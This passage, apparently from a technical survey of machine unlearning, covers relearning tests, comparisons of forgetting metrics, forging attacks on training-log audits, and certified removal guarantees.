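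The result of such a comparison can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, gave unlearned and retrained models 50 updates on 20 examples of the forgotten class. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. The face result suggests residual information, though it comes from a single run. The digit result doesn't prove erasure, because a damaged network can also be slow to learn.

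Another way to avoid teaching the class is to use no real examples at all. *Source-Free Class Relearning* describes a test that needs only the unlearned classifier:

1. Draw random feature vectors and let the head assign each one to a retained class.
2. Keep the most confident assignments as examples of those classes, and relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
3. Retrain the head on these vectors, with the encoder frozen, and test it on real images.

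The relabelled vectors lie near the boundaries between classes, where a suppressed class may have left a gap. Success doesn't prove that the network retained the class, since features learned from other classes may also separate it. The study therefore subtracts the score of a matched retrained model, and only some of the unlearning methods score higher than that model.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

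Retraining a large language model without a particular fact is difficult. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use a control that doesn't require such a retrained model. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, fine-tune it on some of them (T), and test it on the others (V). Learning that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, so if the second fact returns after training on the first, it must already have been in the weights.

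Under one definition, unlearning has removed information when the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer to a question. For example, if the year the World Health Organization was founded has been removed, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had the year been 1949 instead of 1948.

Deeb and Roger mainly used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and four sets of facts:

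- the years of twentieth-century events
- exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, divided by subject so that the groups share little information
- WMDP questions on biology and cyberattacks, with near-duplicates and skill-based questions filtered out
- random birthdays for invented names, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

Each set had five groups of 157 facts, four for T and one for V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set. Their settings lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%.

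The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For the three sets of facts from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%, accuracy on the event dates was still high after retraining.

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate of at least 25%. The two lower results are therefore close to what erasure would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, and warn that tests on such facts may overestimate how well unlearning works. Their evidence comes from a single dataset, but the warning would also apply to TOFU,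 because models usually learn its biographies by fine-tuning.

The method depends on T revealing nothing about V. To check this for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V reached at most 31.2%. Even a small flaw in the dataset can greatly change the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information after unlearning. Most of that recovery disappeared after they removed the duplicates.

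In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that other datasets fail this check. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in TOFU. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved significantly, although it could not have known anything about them, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model pick the right option. The same check could not be run on the three sets of facts from Llama's original training, because no version of the model without those facts was available. The 88% therefore depends on the assumption that the facts are independent.

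Measured recovery also depends on the format of the test. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on retained biology material and tested them on WMDP questions. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they scored the letter of the chosen option, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly after NPO. Recovery on multiple-choice questions may therefore overstate how well a model could give the same answers unprompted.

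Fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated facts can restore forgotten ones if the sentences share a pattern. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama model forget ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover their full names. They fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions about the names of different authors. The questions never mentioned the forgotten authors, but they restored those authors' names more consistently. For example, after unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the questions restored names, while the other facts recovered none. A full name is almost impossible to guess, so this is good evidence of suppression. It also means a relearning test may fail only because it uses the wrong kind of sentence.

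Xiao and colleagues point out that the gain from retraining is hard to interpret when two unlearned models start at different accuracies. The accuracy each model reaches on the held-out facts after retraining is more informative for comparing methods, ideally with models that start at the same accuracy.

Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect suppression by building a model in which they knew the facts remained. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, reaching up to 98% accuracy, and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the others. Training on T brought accuracy on the held-out birthdays back to 83%. The test might still miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the network, because undoing the suppression of one fact would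 not restore the others.

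## How well the measures serve as evidence of erasure

The most direct way to test a measure of forgetting is to apply it to models with a known training history. Lee and colleagues, who devised the unlearning depth score, tested it this way along with 16 behavioural metrics, CKA, Fisher information and the logit lens.

### A comparison of 20 metrics

All the models in the comparison were versions of Llama with one billion weights. The forget set was a tenth of TOFU, or 400 questions. Each metric received a score for faithfulness and another for robustness.

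Faithfulness measures how well a metric separates 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not. The score is an AUC, so guessing would give 0.5. There are 900 possible pairs with one model from each group. A metric with a faithfulness of 0.648 ranks about 583 of them correctly, and one with 0.971 ranks about 874 correctly.

Robustness is about how a metric responds when someone alters an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues made 150 unlearned models, using eight methods with various settings, and either quantised them to 4 bits or fine-tuned them on the forget set for one epoch. If m is the metric's value before the change and m′ the value after it, the two robustness scores are

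Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|) for quantisation, and

R = 1 − |Δᵤ − Δᵣ| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δᵣ|) for relearning,

where Δᵤ is the change in the unlearned model's value and Δᵣ the change in the retrained model's. Q is 1 if quantisation leaves the metric where it was. R is 1 if relearning moves the unlearned and the retrained model by the same amount. Only models that kept at least 80% of the original's usefulness, and that the metric itself had classed as unlearned, count towards these scores.

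An earlier benchmark penalised a metric only when a model seemed to regain knowledge. Lee and colleagues penalise changes in both directions, because quantisation can also make a model's text worse, which lowers its ROUGE score regardless of how much knowledge the model retains.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation (Q) | Relearning (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score (patching) | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
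| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Min-k% | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Of the representation-level measures, patching and the logit lens did very well on faithfulness, while CKA and Fisher information did badly, so looking inside the network is not enough to make a measure reliable. Patching and the logit lens both test for the particular answer that the model should have forgotten. CKA compares the arrangement of all the activations and Fisher information compares the sensitivity of the weights, both of which can change for many reasons other than erasure.

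The way Lee and colleagues used CKA probably made its task harder. For each layer they computed

(Cᵤ − Cₒ) / (1 − Cₒ),

where Cᵤ is the CKA between the model under test and the retrained model, and Cₒ is the CKA between the original and the retrained model. If Cₒ is 0.98, a random change of 0.01 in Cᵤ moves this score by half of its full range. Values of Cₒ close to 1 are likely here, because the original and the retrained model share their pretraining and nine tenths of their TOFU questions. Xu and colleagues used CKA differently, to compare a model with the original and judge whether it would recover, and the comparison of metrics does not test that use.

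CKA's score of 0.013 for relearning can occur without large changes in its value. If relearning changes the retrained model's value by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.001, R is 0.02, and if the two values move in opposite directions, R is 0. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to shifts in the overall geometry, which occur even after brief fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, CKA doesn't show whether an unlearned model responds to relearning as a retrained one does.

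The Fisher information comparison used only the 0.1% of weights in each layer whose Fisher values were most elevated in the retrained model relative to the original. Using ten times as many weights, or a tenth as many, made almost no difference. A model counted as fully erased if its average Fisher value on these weights was at least as high as the retrained model's. If the gradients were computed from the correct answers, as in the empirical Fisher, this rule would count confident suppression as erasure, because suppression gave a higher value than guessing in the one-weight model. The poor score for quantisation is less surprising, because rounding the weights distorts the gradients.

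A larger limitation of the faithfulness test is that none of its 60 models had learned the forget set and then suppressed it. They had either learned it or never seen it. The truth ratio can do well on such models because their outputs reflect whether they learned the forget set. On the relearning test, which is more relevant to suppression, the truth ratio's R falls to 0.234. A behavioural metric gets a low R when models that pass it then regain the answers much faster than a retrained model learns them.

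With only 30 models in each group, a faithfulness near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the sample is too small to show whether patching is more faithful than the truth ratio. Both beat CKA and Fisher information by far more than chance could explain. The result should still be repeated by people who did not invent the winning metric, and on facts from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger's results suggest may be harder to remove than fine-tuned facts like TOFU's. Conditions were also favourable for patching, because all the models came from the same pretrained Llama. The original model's later layers probably could not use activations from a network with different starting weights.

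Lee and colleagues suggest a depth score of 0.77 as the threshold for calling a model erased, because it best separated the two groups of 30. This threshold is lenient. A model trained on half of the forget set scored 0.496, and if the score keeps rising in proportion to the share of answers a model doesn't know, a model at 0.77 could still know about 90 of the 400 answers.

Even so, only two of the eight unlearning methods passed this mark at the settings that looked best on other metrics: AltPO, with 0.816, and UnDIAL, with 0.871. On a combined membership-inference score, where 1 means the same result as for a retrained model, AltPO had 0.952 but UnDIAL only 0.091. UnDIAL therefore had the deepest erasure according to patching, but its outputs were among the furthest from those of a retrained model. It may have pushed the model well past the retrained one, which the depth score cannot show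 because it stops at 1.

### SCRUB by different measures

Measures can also give conflicting results for image classifiers, most clearly with SCRUB. Jeon and colleagues, Yong and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues each used SCRUB to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, and accuracy on that class fell to zero in all three studies. The table shows their figures.

| Measure | Original | SCRUB | Retrained |
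|---|---|---|---|
| Information difference index (Jeon) | 1 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Linear probe on the forgotten class (Yong) | 98.2% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| Linear probe on the forgotten class (Gao) | 94.0% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| Forget-set CKA with retrained models (Yong) | 0.580 | 0.517 | 0.800 |
| Membership inference (Jeon) | – | 19.7% | 10.6% |
| Membership inference (Yong) | 81.1% | 40.2% | 26.3% |

SCRUB did about as well as retraining on the index and the probes, but according to CKA it left the features less like a retrained model's than they had been before unlearning. The membership inference result was between these two.

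Differences between the networks could explain some of this. In Gao and colleagues' version, SCRUB lowered accuracy on the other nine classes from 94.0% to 91.4%, whereas in Yong and colleagues' version that accuracy rose slightly. Yong and colleagues also started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. But their own probe and CKA results conflict just as sharply on the same kind of network, so the measures must account for much of the difference.

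The index depends on how well a classifier can tell images of the forgotten class from all other images. Forget-set CKA uses only images of the forgotten class, here aeroplanes, and centring removes whatever their features have in common, leaving only how the aeroplanes differ from one another. The two measures therefore capture almost entirely separate things.

Suppose a retrained model puts images of aeroplanes over water near the ships and images of aeroplanes in the sky near the birds. SCRUB might instead put large aeroplanes near the lorries and small ones near the birds. In both networks the aeroplanes are mixed with other classes, so a classifier has trouble picking them out and the index is near zero. But the two arrangements differ, so CKA is low.

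Which result matters depends on the claim. The index and probe results support the claim that little information about the class remains. The CKA results refute the claim that the network is equivalent to a retrained one, and the membership inference results suggest that the difference between the two networks affects their outputs.

The favourable result for SCRUB does not extend far beyond this task. When Jeon and colleagues used SCRUB to remove five ImageNet classes, about half of the excess information remained. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an index for SCRUB of 0.702 for 100 ImageNet classes and 0.577 for ten CIFAR-100 classes. A network with an index of 0.702 still holds most of the original's excess information, at least in the last few blocks of layers, which were the only ones Lee, Kim and Kim measured.

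### What a clean result leaves untested

If researchers find no trace of the information in a network with any of the measures, they can conclude that it is gone only by assuming that it would have shown up in the layers, inputs and decoders they chose.

The depth score and the M₄ score may both miss information that a model retains. The depth score covers only the words that state a fact, and Lee and colleagues leave open how to extend it to long answers or multi-step reasoning. A model could score as having forgotten Teodora Vance's birthplace and still use what it learned about her to work out that she is Chilean. Cosma and Finke's M₄ score relies on a memorised record having an unusual position among its neighbours, and they acknowledge that it may miss memorisation that doesn't show up in this way.

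Finding no trace of the forgotten data is stronger evidence of erasure if the researcher knows how small a trace the measure can detect. Researchers can test this by planting a trace of known size. Lee and colleagues did this for the depth score, though only in large steps, when they checked it on models that had missed part of the forget set. With an image classifier, one could train a few networks on the retain set plus 1%, 5% or 20% of the forgotten class, and see at what point a probe does better than it does on a retrained model. If it does better only at 20%, finding no trace cannot rule out a trace of 10%.

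### Methods designed to leave less information

A measure also loses some of its value once people design methods to do well on it. Several recent methods act directly on the features, so the fairest way to judge them is by measures they did not target.

COLA, from Jeon and colleagues, first trains the encoder to pull images of the same retained class tightly together, without using the forget set. As the clusters shrink, the forgotten images tend to collapse into them. COLA then trains the whole network on the retain set to match the head to the new features. In the original study, COLA's index was close to zero on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also did well on two measures that it does not optimise directly, the test with a new head and membership inference. The membership inference attack succeeded on 12.6% of the CIFAR-10 forget set, compared with 10.6% for the retrained model.

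Lee, Kim and Kim could not reproduce a near-zero index on larger tasks. They measured an index of 0.867 for COLA when it removed 100 ImageNet classes and 0.744 when it removed ten CIFAR-100 classes. A near-zero index on one task evidently doesn't predict the index on another. The number of classes, the settings and the choice of layers all differ from the original experiments, so it isn't clear which of them caused the discrepancy.

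Their own method, Erase at the Core, attaches small extra networks to the encoder so that it can train several depths at once. At each depth l it minimises the sum of an ordinary classification loss on the retain set and

−(1/τ) · average of zᵢ · zⱼ,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of a forgotten and a retained image, scaled to length 1, and τ is a constant. Lowering this loss makes forgotten images look more like retained ones. Deeper layers count for more, with weights rising from 0.2 to 1.0 over four stages.

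These are the results for 100 random ImageNet classes, including Kim and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test on bird species:

| | Original | Retrained | COLA | Erase at the Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, retained classes | 76.5% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Information difference index (absolute value) | 1 | 0 | 0.867 | 0.051 |
| CKA with the original | 100% | 86.2% | 89.3% | 38.7% |
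| Bird species classified correctly | 43.0% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

The index is excellent, but training with the loss function optimises for nearly the same thing, since features that resemble those of retained images are hard to tell apart from them. The gains disappear on the other measures. The result differs from the retrained model's by 4.0 points on the bird images and by 1.5 and 2.2 points on two other image collections. COLA, DUCK, pseudo-labelling and DELETE were closer to the retrained model on all three collections. On CIFAR-100, the index for Erase at the Core was 0.291, the best of the ten methods but well above zero.

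Lee, Kim and Kim treat lower CKA with the original model as better. Their method, Erase at the Core, lowers it to 38.7%, while retraining lowers it only to 86.2%, so the method changed the features far more than removing the data would have. Treating lower CKA as better also distorts their overall score, a harmonic mean of nine results, one of which is 100 minus the CKA percentage. Erase at the Core scores 85.8. The retrained model, which is the standard for true forgetting, scores 57.3 by the same formula. SALUN scores higher, at 59.6, although it classified only 35.9% of the test images from retained classes correctly. The overall score therefore shouldn't be used to choose between methods.

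Gao and colleagues try to block suppression at its usual place, the head. They fix the head's weights for each class to the average features of that class, so the head can no longer turn away from a forgotten class while the features stay put. One can add this constraint to most existing methods. On CIFAR-10, with one class removed, it had these effects on accuracy for the forgotten class:

| Method | Own output, without the constraint | Own output, with it | Linear probe, without | Linear probe, with |
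|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| SALUN | 0.0% | 78.1% | 92.6% | 84.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 12.9% | 85.3% | 31.2% |

The probe finds less in every case, but the networks now recognise the class they were supposed to forget. With random labelling, the network still classifies 80.7% of that class's images correctly, which suggests that the method did almost nothing except change the head.

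Gao and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the constraint brings probe accuracy consistently below the retrained model's. Random labelling and SALUN both stay above the retrained model's 77.4%, and when 20 classes were removed from Tiny-ImageNet, only UNSIR fell below the retrained model. Where probe accuracy falls far below the retrained model's, as with UNSIR on CIFAR-10, the network has lost features that a retrained model would have learned from other classes. The main comparison doesn't include CKA or the information difference index, so it doesn't show whether the features came closer to a retrained model's in other respects.

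### The same weights from different data

A person who asks for deletion may want to know whether the company retrained the model without their data, as well as what the network still holds. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove this retraining from the final weights, because different training data can produce the same weights.

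Each training step updates a network's weights using the average gradient of a small batch of examples. In a model with one weight, a batch of two examples with gradients 2 and 4 has an average of 3, as does a batch with gradients 1 and 5, so both lead to the same new weight.

Suppose a company keeps a log of its training, with the weights before each step and the batch it used. An auditor can check the log by recomputing each step and accepting it if the result is within a small distance ε of the recorded weights. To fake the deletion of a record, the company replaces every batch in the log that contains the record with one that lacks it but has nearly the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The company can then show a valid log in which the record never appears, without having changed any of the weights.

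"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that definitions of unlearning that only compare weights are flawed, because training without the record to be erased might have produced the same weights as the original model. It also concludes that an auditor can only verify that a company ran a particular algorithm, which has to be open to outside inspection.

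The first conclusion seems too strong for definitions that compare probabilities. The forged log shows that some sequence of batches without the record leads to these weights, but honest training might be very unlikely to choose that sequence. Thudi and colleagues reply that one could choose the batches so that the probabilities match as well. This works only if the company is free to pick its batches, and Thudi and colleagues leave restrictions on the order of the data to future work. An auditor who fixed the random order in advance would remove most of that freedom.

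Forging the training log also leaves the information in the network unchanged. A language model that answered "Valparaíso" before the forgery will still do so afterwards, and a probe or a patching test would find the same features. The forging argument shows that a claim about how a model was produced needs evidence from the training process. Measures of residual information can still be useful, since they test what the network contains.

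Whether forging works in practice depends on how closely the forged steps can match the original ones. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from forging with those that an honest log produces. Honest errors arise because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In four small networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, the honest errors were at most about 10⁻⁶ with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

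When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch in 32-bit training, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest errors, so an auditor would easily notice them. Replacing a single example in a large batch was harder to detect, with errors between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the size of honest ones. In bfloat16, a less precise number format, some single-example forgeries produced errors no larger than honest ones.

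This last case matters most for privacy, because a deletion request often concerns one record. The forger still has to replace that record every time it occurs, usually once per pass through the data. This may be easy late in training, when the network already fits the example and its gradient is close to zero, but early in training the gradient is large and a good substitute is hard to find. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks would not fool a well-informed auditor.

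The auditor has to choose ε well. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, honest errors were about 10⁻⁸ when the same type of processor repeated the work, but could reach 10⁻⁶ on a different type. A limit of 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject some honest companies. Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no error, and proved that existing attacks cannot meet that standard. Accepting no error is workable if the auditor has the original hardware and software and turns off the settings that vary the order of operations, as Suliman and colleagues confirmed.

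Better attacks may exist. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues show that finding a batch with exactly the same gradient means solving a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. A usable solution must also consist of real images, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a proper label. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding such a solution is computationally infeasible.

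All these defences rely on the training log. The original argument still applies to someone who has only the final weights, because they have no steps to recompute. Checking a log can also expose private data to the auditor. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The framework includes defences against two known forging methods: searching random batches, and swapping each deleted example for its nearest neighbour in the same class.

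### Certified removal

Certified removal starts from the procedure and proves something about every model that it could produce. The usual guarantee resembles the one that Mercuri and colleagues describe, with the same factor of e^ε (this ε is unrelated to the auditor's limit), but it covers the weights and allows a small extra probability δ. For every set S of possible weights,

P(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained weights in S) + δ,

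and the same holds with the two models exchanged.

An (ε, δ) unlearning guarantee covers every measure that depends on the weights, including those not yet invented. For any such test, such as a probe with a pass mark, the probability that an unlearned model fails is at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model fails, plus δ. If 5% of retrained models fail, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most 5.5% of unlearned models can fail. Probes, patches and relearning experiments cannot establish such a bound for every possible test, however many are run. The guarantee weakens as ε or δ grows. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so the bound in this example exceeds 100% and provides no information.

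The usual way to get such a guarantee is to prove that the unlearned weights lie within some distance d of the retrained ones, and then add enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. In the standard recipe from differential privacy, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of

σ = d · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

With d = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 0.97, nearly ten times the distance to be hidden. Noise of this size is added to every weight separately, so in ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, it would typically move the network a total distance of about 3,200. Shaping the noise reduces the harm, as Golatkar and colleagues did with Fisher information, but their networks still lost accuracy, and the bound on what remained was loose.

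Proving a useful value of d is difficult too. It is feasible for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. Jeon and colleagues describe certified methods as often impractical for large models, so most researchers use methods without guarantees and then have to measure the result.

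Retraining from scratch requires neither the noise nor the proof, but it takes more computing time. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, retraining on ImageNet without five classes took about 44 hours, compared with under three hours for COLA. Thudi and colleagues describe a faster version called SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the network trained on it, which is about a tenth of the work if there are ten equal parts. But a company has to set this up before it trains the model, and each network learns from less data, which can lower accuracy.

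A certificate must also hold for the model that the company released. Thudi and colleagues point out that certified methods still need an audit, because the guarantee applies only if the owner ran the certified algorithm. Representation-level measures can help by exposing a false certificate. If a company claims a small ε and δ, but its models repeatedly fail a probe that retrained models almost always pass, either the proof is wrong or the company did not follow the procedure.
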